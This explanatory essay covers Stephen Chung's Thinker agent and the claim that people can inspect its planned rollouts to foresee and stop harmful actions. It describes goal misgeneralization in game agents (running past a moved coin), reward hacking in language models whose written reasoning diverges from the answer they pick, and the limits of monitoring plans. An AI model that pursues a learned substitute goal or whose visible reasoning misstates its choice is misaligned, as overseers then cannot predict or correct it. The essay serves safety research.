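# Stephen Chung's safety argument for reinforcement learning agents whose plans people can inspect

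## The problem of agents that learn the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated road, receives numerical rewards for some outcomes, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Engineers choose the reward and the environment but don't write down the behaviour itself, so nobody can be quite sure what the agent has learned to aim for. Stephen Chung, a computer scientist, built an agent that tries out actions in a learned simulation before it acts for real. Chung and his co-authors argue that people who watch these trials can foresee harmful behaviour and prevent it.

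### The parts of an agent

A commuter driving home looks at the road at each junction and chooses a turn. The rule that leads from the view to the turn is the driver's *policy*. In an artificial agent, the policy is usually a neural network. In this example, reaching the front door brings a *reward* of 10 and nothing else brings any. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, a sum of rewards in which γ, a number just under 1, slightly discounts later ones. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 10 that lies a hundred steps ahead counts for about 9. The *value* of a junction is a network's estimate of this sum from there onward, so it rises as the driver nears home.

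A driver who knows the town can also work out what would happen on the bridge at half past five. That knowledge is a *world model*; in an agent, it is a learned network that predicts what follows a given action. *Planning* means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of possible future actions, as when the driver compares the bridge with the ring road before reaching the turning. Most evenings, drivers go home without planning. Chung used the drive home as the example of habit in *Ming Hay Chung*, a profile by the Harding Distinguished Postgraduate Scholars Programme, and contrasted it with an unfamiliar tennis shot, where a player may first imagine hitting the ball from the left and from the right.

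*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) sorts agents into three types by whether they plan and where the planning happens. An explicit planning agent uses a separate world model or simulator. MuZero runs many action sequences through a learned model, using a search procedure that its designers wrote by hand, while Thinker, Chung's own agent, learns how to use its model. An implicit planning agent has no such model, yet behaves as if it plans. The standard example is DRC, a network that does better at puzzles when it gets more computation before each move. Its designers took this as a sign of planning somewhere in its activations. Non-planning agents, such as IMPALA, have no world model, show no such signs of planning, and typically do badly at tasks that require foresight. The distinction between DRC and IMPALA is therefore based on behaviour,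 since neither has an identifiable planning component.

### Competence in pursuit of the wrong thing

Suppose a driver learned to drive in a town where home was always at the end of the tram line. The rules "drive home" and "follow the tram line" would have produced the same turns every evening. If home then moved, a driver who had learned the second rule would still steer expertly and stop at every red light, but would arrive at the wrong address.

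*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. David Krueger, Chung's doctoral supervisor at Cambridge, had joined as a co-author by the time the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent enters a situation unlike its training and keeps its skills, but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one. If the agent can no longer act competently in the new situation, that is a capability failure instead. Langosco and colleagues consider the wrong goal more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. This may understate the harm accidents can do, but the difference in danger is real and grows with the agent's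 abilities.

Langosco and colleagues' main experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles that kill on contact, and collects a single coin at the far right. In this experiment, the agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and 0 for everything else. It saw only the screen's pixels and trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin against the right-hand wall. It became good at the game. When the experimenters then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

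How often this happens is hard to measure, because a character running right will touch many coins by accident. The 2021 experimenters therefore also computed how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. A later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that took no account of the coin got it in 55.50%. The gap of 3.63 points may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A tester who saw only the 59% figure would probably conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin and sometimes failing.

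Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates value and steers the actor's training. Across 950 screen images, the critic's estimate rose sharply at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor kept moving right and went through all 114 times it reached the wall. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned about the coin. Someone using the critic's estimates to predict the agent's next move would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall each time.

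Agents learned wrong goals in other games too. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. Another learned to reach a yellow line and, when given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, took the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels held twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent gathered keys it had no use for, and sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

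All of this depends on the phrase "appears to pursue", and the 2021 paper offers a test for it. The test compares how probable the observed path would be for an agent heading towards some goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable it would be for a "device", a fixed table of reactions with no goal. If the reward is low and the first probability is higher, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. On a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to an outdated goal were goal-directed, and 0.07 for the aimless path of a failed agent. But the experimenters had constructed these paths themselves to imitate each kind of failure. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable for trained agents in complex environments, so in practice someone still has to watch the agent and guess its goal.

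### Why a good training score hides the fault

On every level where the coin is at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" earn exactly the same reward, so more training on such levels can't distinguish the two goals. Testing on new levels, the usual safeguard, doesn't help either if they come from the same generator. CoinRun's terrain and obstacles varied enormously, which forced the agent to become skilful, but the coin's position never varied, and only that variation would have shown which goal the agent had learned.

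An agent then learns whichever of the two rules is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn the substitute when the substitute relies on simpler features than the intended goal or brings feedback more often, as keys do compared with chests.

Learning the wrong goal is also different from being given a flawed reward function. An agent that exploits a flawed reward function scores high while doing something its designers dislike. In CoinRun, the reward was right, but the agent scored badly once the coin had moved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the first problem, goal misspecification, from the second, goal misgeneralisation, and still uses the moved coin to illustrate the second.

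Language models can fail in the same way. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was factually correct. On questions with shuffled options, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 0.82 to 0.31, close to chance, and it chose A 94% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided this failure. Some of the models that failed worked out the right number in their written reasoning but still picked A, which is a problem for attempts to read an agent's intentions from its visible deliberation.

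### Repairing the training

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues scattered coins over the rightmost fifth of each level and got an agent that found coins anywhere. But somebody has to know which coincidence to break. That is easy in a game with one coin, but for a system that acts in the real world it may require knowing in advance which wrong goal the agent would learn.

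Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, try to automate the search for levels that separate the true goal from the substitute. Krueger is a co-author, and they thank Chung for advice on training algorithms. They first show why such levels may not help if they are rare. Suppose they make up a fraction α of training levels, and total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on each separating level, so it loses at most α on average. If one level in a hundred separates the goals, that is at most 0.01. Real training never reaches the exact optimum but stops within some margin ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the agent with the wrong goal is within that margin, and training may settle on it.

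Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents to minimize regret instead of maximizing average reward. Regret is the gap between what the agent earns on a level and what the best possible policy would earn there. An adversary keeps choosing the levels where regret is largest, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there, so the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to follow it. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of optimal for this objective also earns within ε of the best achievable reward on any mixture of the available levels.

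In practice the guarantee does not always hold. The team built three small grid games and varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two games and 1% in the third. Agents given regret-based training usually learned the right goal at smaller shares, and the strongest version of that training worked at every share above zero. But that version used an exact calculation of the best possible score on each level, which is rarely possible in real tasks. When the same method used an estimate from the agent's past results instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game, because high scores on the separating levels were so hard to reach by luck that the estimated regret was small. The approach also assumes that separating situations can arise in the simulator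 and that the reward is correct in them.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

If training cannot rule out a wrong goal, the next best thing would be to know which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a different object in a second stage. For their main analysis, they tested each of 108 agents on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. They placed both objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair.

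The agents' choices were consistent, although nothing in the training had required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, like a chess rating, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when the second never rewarded them, so a developer who retrains an agent on a better goal can't assume that the old one is gone.

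Shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour in these mazes, but the agent in the 2021 experiments that preferred the yellow gem to the red line chose by colour. Both sets of agents used convolutional networks, so a rule of thumb from one maze may not apply even to another maze. Brown and Young get better predictions from a small mathematical model that simulates how an agent's preferences change during training. After being fitted to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, they tested only one network design, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent, and a variant of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Forecasts of this kind are still some way off for systems with long and messy training histories.

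Chung's work concerns the remaining option, which is to watch the agent itself. Chung entered Cambridge in 2022 to work under Krueger, after a master's degree at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with Andrew Barto, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Krueger's field was AI safety, but the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's page *Stephen Chung* describes the doctoral project as being about agents that learn to plan as flexibly as animals do. Chung has since completed the thesis and founded a start-up, Dualverse AI, according to the Harding Distinguished Postgraduate Scholars Programme's page *Dr Ming Hay Chung*.

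Chung and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose policy might run a red light to save time. A few seconds' warning would be enough for a passenger to brake, even without a complete account of what training has made the car value. The example raises the question of whether people can see what an agent is about to do before it does it.

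## The Thinker agent and its visible plans

Thinker, the agent that Chung built at Cambridge, makes its plans visible as a by-product of the way it works. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, aimed mainly to improve planning. They list interpretability as one advantage among several and support it with visualizations, namely a figure of one round of planning and videos of whole games. Their phrase is "easy interpretation of the agent's plan". That is a modest claim about what people can look at, and they ran no experiment on whether people who look can tell what the agent will do. (A later paper with the same main title, by Chung, Du and Fu (2025), describes a different method, for language models.)

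### How Thinker chooses a move

The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes boxes onto marked squares. The character can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Before each real move, Thinker takes 19 imaginary steps. In an imaginary step, the agent picks an action such as "up" and sends it to its world model instead of the game. The world model predicts the next screen, any reward, and the value of the new position. The next imaginary step continues from there, so consecutive steps build up a rollout. On the twentieth step, the agent makes a real move in the game, and a new round of planning begins from the resulting position. Chung and colleagues call the number of steps in a round K, so here K = 20.

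With each imaginary action, the agent also decides whether to reset, which means dropping the current rollout and returning to the real position to try something else. The algorithm forces a reset after five steps in one rollout. The agent has to learn how best to divide its nineteen steps, which are enough for three full-length rollouts and one of four steps, or for a larger number of short ones.

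At every step, the agent receives a table of numbers that summarizes the search so far. For each action at the real position and each action at the current imagined position, the table gives the number of times the agent has tried it and the mean and best scores of the rollouts that followed. The table also includes the output of a "base policy", a network that learns to copy the agent's real moves and so approximates what the agent would do without planning. For a game with five possible actions, the table holds 79 numbers.

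The score of a rollout is its *rollout return*. For a rollout of n steps with predicted rewards r₁ to rₙ, ending in a state with predicted value vₙ, the return is

γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ + γⁿ⁺¹vₙ

where γ is the discount, 0.97 in Sokoban. Suppose that a two-step rollout walks up to a box and pushes it onto a target, with no reward for the first step, a reward of 1 for the second, and a predicted value of 2 afterwards. Its return is 0.97² × 1 + 0.97³ × 2, or about 2.77. Another two-step rollout pushes the box into a corner. It brings no reward, and the world model puts the value of the stuck position at 0.5, so the return is 0.97³ × 0.5, or about 0.46. Without the value at the end, trapping a box would score the same as walking across an empty floor, because five steps rarely reach the end of a level. When the researchers removed the base policy and the value estimates, the agent failed to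 learn.

The agent doesn't have to make the move with the highest return. The table is an input to a neural network, which IMPALA, a standard learning algorithm, trains on the rewards from real steps. Imaginary steps earn no reward in the game, so they help only if they lead to better real moves. In the main experiments, Chung and colleagues added a bonus for finding better rollouts and faded it to zero during training, but leaving it out made no significant difference. They didn't apply this bonus to real moves, because the agent could then have collected it by standing still and imagining good plans. That would have been a small example of a flawed reward, which the previous section distinguished from a wrongly learned goal.

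The researchers list this shared reward as another advantage and call it "aligned objective". They mean only that planning and acting serve the same reward, whereas "aligned" in AI safety usually means that a system's goals match what people want. An agent that had learned to run to the wall in CoinRun could still use Thinker to plan its way there.

### How the world model draws its pictures

The world model consists of two recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a block of numbers, called its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. People can't read these numbers directly.

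The first network predicts screens and rewards. It compresses the current screen into a hidden state, a 6-by-6 grid with 128 numbers in each cell. To predict the effect of an action such as "up", it computes a new grid from the current grid and the action. It uses the new grid to predict the reward and the chance that the game ends, and a decoder expands the grid into a full picture. Repeating this gives a picture for every step of a rollout. The second network takes the real screen, the sequence of actions and the predicted pictures, and estimates the value of each predicted position and the agent's likely next move there.

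Both networks learn from records of real play. The model starts from a stored position, predicts five steps ahead, and adjusts to reduce the difference between its predictions and what happened. Chung and colleagues train the two networks separately, so an error in a value estimate can't change the pictures the first network draws. This helps an observer because it ties the pictures to the real game and leaves little room for them to become a private code between the networks.

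The pictures also depend on how training measures the difference between a predicted screen and the real one. The researchers pass both through the second network's encoder, which extracts features from an image, and compare those features rather than the pixels. Because the encoder is used to predict values and moves, differences that matter for play count much more than others. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a model trained by comparing pixels drew good pictures except that the ball was missing. A ball of eight pixels, say, would fill about 0.1% of an 80-by-80 screen, so omitting it would barely raise the pixel error. When training compared features, the model usually learned to include the ball early on.

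The feature comparison has a drawback for safety. Training does little to make the second network register things that don't affect the reward, so the pictures may leave them out even when they are what an observer is worried about. In 2024, Chung and colleagues restored the pixel comparison alongside the feature comparison so that the pictures would also show details irrelevant to reward, and the agent played no worse. Using both looks like the sensible default, though Sokoban, with its large tiles, is an easy case.

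### Results in Sokoban and Atari

After 50 million frames of training, Thinker solved 95% of Sokoban levels. DRC's designers had reported 93% at the same point for their agent, the strongest before Thinker. The difference was larger at 20 million frames, when Thinker solved 88% and DRC 80%. By 50 million frames, IMPALA on its own reached 45% and MuZero 21%. The gap between Thinker and MuZero overstates the benefit of learned planning, because the two agents also had different world models. In 2024, Chung and colleagues gave Thinker's two-part model to MuZero, which then did better than in the 2023 comparison but still worse than Thinker.

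The second test was a set of 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play counts as 0% and a human player as 100%. After 200 million frames, the median score was 261% with Thinker and 102% for the same learning algorithm without it. An older agent, LASER, had reached 431%. Chung and colleagues, who had tuned Thinker only on Sokoban, did not present it as the best Atari player of 2023.

Results also varied widely between games. In the shooting game Chopper Command, Thinker raised the score from 1,046 to 843,973, perhaps because it could predict the paths of fast-moving objects. In Alien, the score fell from 13,869 to 230. Most games had a single training run, so the individual scores are less reliable than the median.

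### Evidence that the plans guide the moves

Watching rollouts is useful only if they influence what the agent does. In one experiment, Chung and colleagues replaced all the agent's imaginary actions with random ones. The agent did much worse, even though it kept its world model, table and real rewards. So the choice of what to simulate affects how well the agent performs, and the agent had learned to choose well.

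Another experiment varied the number of planning steps a fully trained agent got before each move. With planning, the agent solved significantly more levels than the base policy did without it.

Chung and colleagues compared Thinker's real moves with its rollouts over 20,000 rounds of planning to find out which plan the agent follows, since a gain from extra computation doesn't show this. The same limit applies to the DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Most of Thinker's real moves were the ones it had tried most often in its rollouts or the ones that had led to the highest returns. The best return was the most informative of these statistics.

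A person could also follow the agent's rollouts, at least in a replay, because they total only 19 steps per move. The search procedure that MuZero uses needed 1,280 simulation steps per move to solve as many levels with the same world model, which a person could hardly follow. The agent tends to continue a rollout while it goes well and to reset when it goes badly, for instance when a box gets stuck.

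However, the agent may have considered and rejected a bad rollout. In the Breakout videos, the agent sometimes misses the ball in a rollout and then hits it in the game. Someone who sees a simulated car run a red light can't tell from that rollout alone whether the agent is about to do it or has ruled it out. Chung and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that it is generally unknown which of Thinker's simulated actions the agent will choose, and they used all the rollouts in their prediction experiment.

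### What the pictures leave out

The agent doesn't receive the predicted pictures that people watch. In the main experiments, its inputs were the table and the hidden states of both parts of the world model, which together come to 9,216 numbers. The pictures have some influence, because the second network uses them as input when it estimates values. But that network also receives the real screen and the actions, and it can learn to ignore the pictures. Chung and colleagues intended this, so that badly predicted pictures wouldn't spoil the value estimates. The design is reasonable, but it means that the agent can move well after a wrong picture, and that a correct picture may not explain the move that follows.

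The agent also has its own memory of the last 40 steps, or two rounds of planning, so a move can depend on a rollout from the previous round. This dependence looks avoidable. Removing the memory did not notably hurt performance, since the table already summarizes the rollouts, and it cut the training time from seven days to three. The agent failed to learn to plan only when the researchers removed both the memory and the table's summary statistics.

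The hidden states are harder to dismiss, because Chung and colleagues thought the agent probably uses the rich information in them to choose both real and imaginary actions. They left a full investigation for later. A side result shows how hard it is to guess which inputs an agent relies on. An agent that received the table but took no imaginary steps did worse than an ordinary agent without the table. They suspected that it was relying too heavily on the table's value estimates, and hiding the table at random 20% of the time restored its performance.

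A more direct test is to alter the pictures and check whether the agent's play changes. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes such a test on Agima, a single model that proposes moves, draws their outcomes, and uses its drawings as input for the next decision. Agima solved 40% of four-box Sokoban puzzles when it received the real board only once every five moves. It solved 1% when the experimenters replaced its drawings with blank grey images, and none when they substituted the last real view of the board. In Pacman, correct pictures raised its success rate from 37% to 81%. Agima clearly uses its drawings, at least when it has no more recent view of the game.

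There is no comparable result for Thinker, but its code lets users add the predicted picture to the agent's inputs. Chung and colleagues proposed letting the agent see both real and predicted pictures to improve performance, since the hidden state may be harder to learn from than the screen in some Atari games. An agent that sees pictures as well as the hidden state could still rely on the hidden state, so the tampering test would still be necessary.

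### Limits of the planning itself

Thinker needs a lot of computation, because every real move takes 20 steps of computation and the world model needs training as well. On a machine with two A100 processors, a Sokoban run took about seven days, compared with two for DRC and one for an ordinary agent. The world model is also deterministic, so it predicts only one outcome for each sequence of actions. Chung and colleagues warn that this may work badly where chance plays a part. For example, a rollout for a driving agent might show another driver braking but not the possibility that they won't brake.

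Thinker also plans only in single actions, such as one press of a joystick. In the Atari game Qbert, the character moves to a new box only once every five or more actions, so a five-step plan amounts to one decision. Each action in the Atari experiments lasted four frames, so five actions covered 20 frames, or a third of a second at 60 frames per second. The passenger in Chung's self-driving example would need a plan covering a few seconds. Raising the limit to ten steps in Sokoban slowed early learning and left the final result about the same, so an agent can plan further ahead but may gain no reward from doing so.

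The last limit the researchers name is the fixed length of each round, which wastes computation on easy moves. In the 2025 paper *Dynamic Thinker*, Wang, Chung and others gave the agent an extra action that ends the search, and a small penalty for every step. They tested it on a packing puzzle with nine items and a weight limit. At one penalty level, the new agent averaged 4.5 steps per move and scored 0.960 out of a possible 1, while the best fixed-length version used nine steps and scored 0.948. The fixed length had guaranteed an observer some simulated steps before every move. But at that same penalty level, the new agent learned to choose its first item without any search, which would have left an observer with no plan to inspect.

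## Testing whether visible plans predict behaviour

Thinker leaves a record of its planning that people can watch, but the record matters for safety only if it indicates what the agent will do next. In 2024, Chung and colleagues measured how well it predicts the agent's actions. They wanted forecasts so that the passenger in the red-light example could have time to brake and other drivers could know whether the car will turn left or right.

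### The safety argument

An agent that plans with a separate world model produces rollouts, which are easier to interpret than a network's activations. An observer who sees the rollouts can predict the agent's actions better than one who sees only the current situation. If the prediction comes early enough, the observer can stop the agent before it does harm.

In their 2024 paper, Chung, Niekum and Krueger cite experiments by Langosco and colleagues on wrongly learned goals, but conclude only that better predictability could make agents safer to deploy in areas such as driving and healthcare. They regard interrupting an agent as a last resort, for use alongside methods that train agents to respect safety constraints. In their slides, Chung and colleagues call their goal "orthogonal" to such training, because they try to predict what a trained policy will do without changing it.

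Readable plans seem to have been a welcome side effect of an agent that Chung built for other purposes. Chung's summary of the doctoral thesis *Learning to Plan with Reinforcement Learning*, published by the Harding Distinguished Postgraduate Scholars Programme, doesn't mention safety, although the thesis would be the natural place for a fuller version of the argument. Chung writes there that handcrafted planning methods such as AlphaGo's work mainly in restricted domains like board games, and believes that learned planning is more general and essential for general intelligence. An earlier Harding profile lists AI alignment last among Chung's four research interests.

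### How the experiment worked

The experiment starts with a trained agent whose policy is fixed. A separate neural network, the predictor, learns from records of the agent's play. At step t it receives the state Sₜ and the action Aₜ that the agent has just chosen. In *action prediction*, it predicts the next five actions, Aₜ₊₁ to Aₜ₊₅, and the prediction counts as correct only if all five are right. In *event prediction*, it estimates the probability that a given event will happen at least once in the next five steps.

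The game was Sokoban with four boxes. The researchers painted a random empty tile blue, and the event to predict was whether the character would stand on it within five steps. The tile worked like ordinary floor and had no effect on the reward. They measured event prediction by the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted events that happened and the share of actual events that were predicted. A predictor that always answers "no" scores zero, even if the event is so rare that "no" is nearly always right.

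The researchers trained MuZero, Thinker, DRC and IMPALA for 25 million transitions (steps of play) each, and repeated this with three random seeds. They then recorded 50,000 transitions to train the predictors and 10,000 to test them on levels absent from their training data. To find out how much data the predictors needed, they trained some on as few as 1,000 transitions.

A baseline predictor received only the state and the action. Other predictors also received part of the agent's inner state, meaning the computations that lead to an action. The gains over the baseline differed by type of agent:

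| Agent | Extra information given to the predictor | Gain in predicting five actions | Gain in predicting the blue-tile event |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The rollout its search visited most often | From 40% to 87% | Significant |
| Thinker | All rollouts, with the table of search statistics | Similar to MuZero's | Significant |
| DRC | The hidden state at every internal step | Moderate | None |
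| IMPALA | The output of the last convolutional layer | Moderate to minimal | None |

### What the plans added

MuZero's rise from 40% to 87%, with 50,000 training transitions, is large. If errors on the five actions were independent, the predictor's accuracy on a single action would have risen from about 83% to about 97%.

The researchers did not find this surprising, since MuZero is built to follow its search and Thinker learns to follow its own. But both agents plan again before every move, so they can abandon at step t+1 the plan they made at step t. The high accuracy means that in Sokoban later searches mostly agreed with earlier ones. *A Framework for Predictable Actor-Critic Control* (Coad, Ault and colleagues, 2022) proposes an agent that instead announces its next n actions and follows them, which makes it more predictable but somewhat reduces its performance. The paper also adds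 a rule for deciding when to keep to the plan. MuZero and Thinker don't commit to their plans, so the plans would probably predict their behaviour less reliably in an environment with more surprises than Sokoban.

One difficulty from the 2023 work is that an observer can't tell which simulated actions the agent has rejected. Thinker's predictor received all of the agent's rollouts, good and bad, and still gained about as much as MuZero's predictor did from a single rollout. It evidently learned which rollouts to rely on, perhaps with the help of the search statistics. However, it learned from thousands of examples, which a passenger would not have.

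It is unclear how much the pictures contributed, because the researchers didn't test the predictor with the actions alone. The predictor received the predicted states, rewards and actions of each rollout, and the actions in MuZero's top rollout are almost enough to tell what it will do. The 87% is therefore good evidence that plans predict actions, but weaker evidence that people need to see pictures.

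MuZero doesn't normally produce pictures. Its usual world model predicts rewards, values and likely moves. This fits the principle in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a useful model predicts what the decision algorithm needs, not necessarily every detail of the world. But an observer often needs the other details. In this experiment MuZero used Thinker's world model, so the result doesn't apply directly to MuZero as originally designed.

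For DRC and IMPALA, the hidden activations also helped predict actions, but far less. The paper describes both gains as moderate. In the slides, Chung and colleagues call IMPALA's gain minimal and say that the order of the gains matches how much planning each type of agent does. The paper's explanation is more cautious. The activations may contain plans, or they may just describe the board more conveniently than the raw screen does. The second explanation seems likelier for IMPALA, which shows no signs of planning, and it could account for some of DRC's gain too.

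Activations from these two agents didn't help predict the blue-tile event. The researchers suggest that the agents ignore the tile because it doesn't affect the reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because the predictor also received the current screen, which showed the blue tile, and could in principle have combined the tile's position with the next moves it inferred from the activations. An additional experiment supports part of the explanation. Event prediction improved slightly when the researchers gave the predictor IMPALA's earlier layers as well as its last one, probably because the earlier layers still held the tile's location.

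With an explicit planning agent, engineers can decide what the world model must show. The model here drew the blue tile because of the added pixel comparison, even though it was trained without regard to which event the researchers would later ask about. This is an advantage for safety because the things a badly designed reward leaves out are often what people care about.

### Simulating the agent from outside

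The paper also tests a method that doesn't require the agent to plan. The researchers train a world model, place a copy of the agent in it, and let the copy act for five steps. They then give the resulting rollout to the predictor, along with the real state and action. Chung and colleagues compare reading an agent's inner state to recording an animal's neural activity, and simulation to putting the animal in an artificial world and watching what it does. If the world model were perfect, running enough simulations would give the true probabilities of future actions and events.

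In Sokoban, where the world model was nearly perfect, predictors given simulated rollouts of DRC and IMPALA predicted both actions and events better than predictors given MuZero's and Thinker's plans. One rollout was enough because the agents and the world model were deterministic.

The most predictable agents in the main experiment were the two that had no readable plan, which counts against the argument from visible plans. An engineer with an accurate world model could keep whichever agent performs best and run a separate simulation to predict its behaviour.

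However, the experiment doesn't show whether simulation would also beat plan reading on the same agent, because the researchers used simulation only on DRC and IMPALA, and plan reading with explicit rollouts only on MuZero and Thinker. They didn't simulate MuZero and Thinker because simulating five steps of an agent that itself looks five steps ahead requires a world model that stays accurate for ten, and they wanted every method to use a model trained for five.

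### When the world model is wrong

Accurate world models are hard to get outside games, as the researchers acknowledge for driving. They therefore repeated the tests under three conditions that made the world model worse.

The researchers first shrank the network from 128 channels to 32. Its pictures then showed a box passing through a wall, and the blue tile disappeared. In a second test, they replaced the agent's action with no action 25% of the time, so the chance of five actions in a row all taking effect was 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The world model could predict only one outcome per action, so it drew a character that gradually faded as its position became less certain. In the last test, the game displayed the character up to one step from its true position, and the character vanished from the predicted pictures entirely.

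When the world model was imperfect, action prediction generally lost less accuracy with plan reading than with simulation. The researchers attribute this to the different roles the world model plays in the two methods. A planning agent has learned to act with its own imperfect model, and MuZero's search depends more on accurate predictions of reward and value than on accurate images. An agent like DRC has never seen a fading character or a box inside a wall, so a poor simulation that shows them may confuse it and make it act differently than it would in the real game.

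The slides include a conjecture, placed before the experiment's results, that plan reading will likely do better than simulation unless the world model is close to the truth. The results give it some support. But the researchers mainly compared how much each method's score dropped, and simulation had started with a higher score, so a smaller drop doesn't guarantee a better final forecast. They also trained only one agent per algorithm in each condition. All four agents played badly in the version with the uncertain position, so it is a poor test of a worry about competent agents.

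Plan reading was more robust for predicting the agent's actions, but the results for events were mixed, with each method sometimes ahead. The researchers suspect that the poor world model often got the event wrong, so knowing the agent's actions didn't help. The result for events matters more for safety, because an ordinary action such as "drive forward" becomes dangerous when the light is red. If the world model fails to show the light, an observer may predict every movement of the car correctly and still miss the violation.

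### From a forecast to a rescue

No person took part in the prediction tests. The predictor was a convolutional network followed by a three-layer transformer, and it learned from up to 50,000 recorded steps of the agent it was forecasting. The results show that the rollouts contain information about future behaviour. The tests did not measure whether a passenger could extract that information at a glance. An experiment by Kandul and colleagues, cited in the 2024 paper, gives some reason for doubt, since people in it predicted human performance better than an artificial agent's.

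When the observer is a trained predictor, it may fail in an unfamiliar situation at the same time as the agent, because it has learned from the agent's normal behaviour. The Sokoban test levels were new to the predictors, but they came from the same game and followed the same rules. The agents in the experiment were mostly trying to do what their designers intended, and none was known to have learned a wrong goal.

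The researchers list the single environment and the small number of algorithms as limitations. The five-step horizon is another limitation. Five steps may be enough to show that a character is about to push a box into a corner, but in Atari they covered only a third of a second. Training also does not necessarily favour longer plans. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports tests of MuZero in Sokoban, Go, Atari and other environments, where planning helped most during learning and deep, precise plans were often unnecessary for a high reward. An engineer could turn off planning after training to save computation, which would leave observers with no plans to inspect.

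The researchers also never used a prediction to stop an agent. They leave such safety mechanisms to future work, so the last step of the argument remains untested. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a world model can help an agent notice danger earlier but can't replace a separate safety layer. A University of York post on world models makes a similar point about assurance, which takes more than prediction because it requires confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe under uncertainty and changing conditions.

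Stopping an agent has drawbacks too, and the 2024 paper warns that false alarms can lead people to shut down an agent that would have done nothing wrong. In a made-up example, a car is about to run a red light at 100 out of 100,000 moments, and a monitor catches 90% of these while raising a false alarm at 1% of the other moments. It would give 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones, or about eleven false alarms for each real one. Braking hard eleven times for nothing could well be more dangerous than running one red light. The monitor would need a far lower rate of false alarms, or the car would need to respond more gently, such as by slowing down.

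### A planning agent in CoinRun

In a hypothetical test, engineers train a Thinker agent on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right-hand wall, and the agent learns to reach the wall. They then give it a level with the coin on a ledge in the middle.

As the character approaches the ledge, the agent tries two rollouts of five steps each. In one, the character runs under the ledge and continues to the right. In the other, it jumps up and touches the coin on the fifth step. The world model's training data contained rewards only at the wall, so it predicts no reward for either rollout. The value network has learned to assign higher values to positions near the wall. It gives the first rollout's final position a value of 6 and the second's 5. At a discount of 0.97, the returns are 0.97⁶ × 6, or about 5.00, and 0.97⁶ × 5, or about 4.16, so the agent runs past the coin.

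An observer who saw both rollouts and their returns would have good reason to expect this. If they knew that the coin was the point of the game, they would have a moment to stop the agent. This is the benefit claimed in the safety argument, and it holds here even though the agent has learned the wrong goal and its world model predicts the wrong reward. The pictures only need to show correctly where the character and the coin will be.

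The observer would know much less about why the agent ran past the coin. The same plan would fit an agent whose goal is to reach the wall, one that always moves right, or one that treats the coin as an obstacle. The rejected rollout gives a clue that behaviour alone would not, since the agent simulated touching the coin and its value network did not assign that a high value. With more rollouts like this, a careful observer could rule out some explanations, but would still have to infer the goal because it isn't in the plan.

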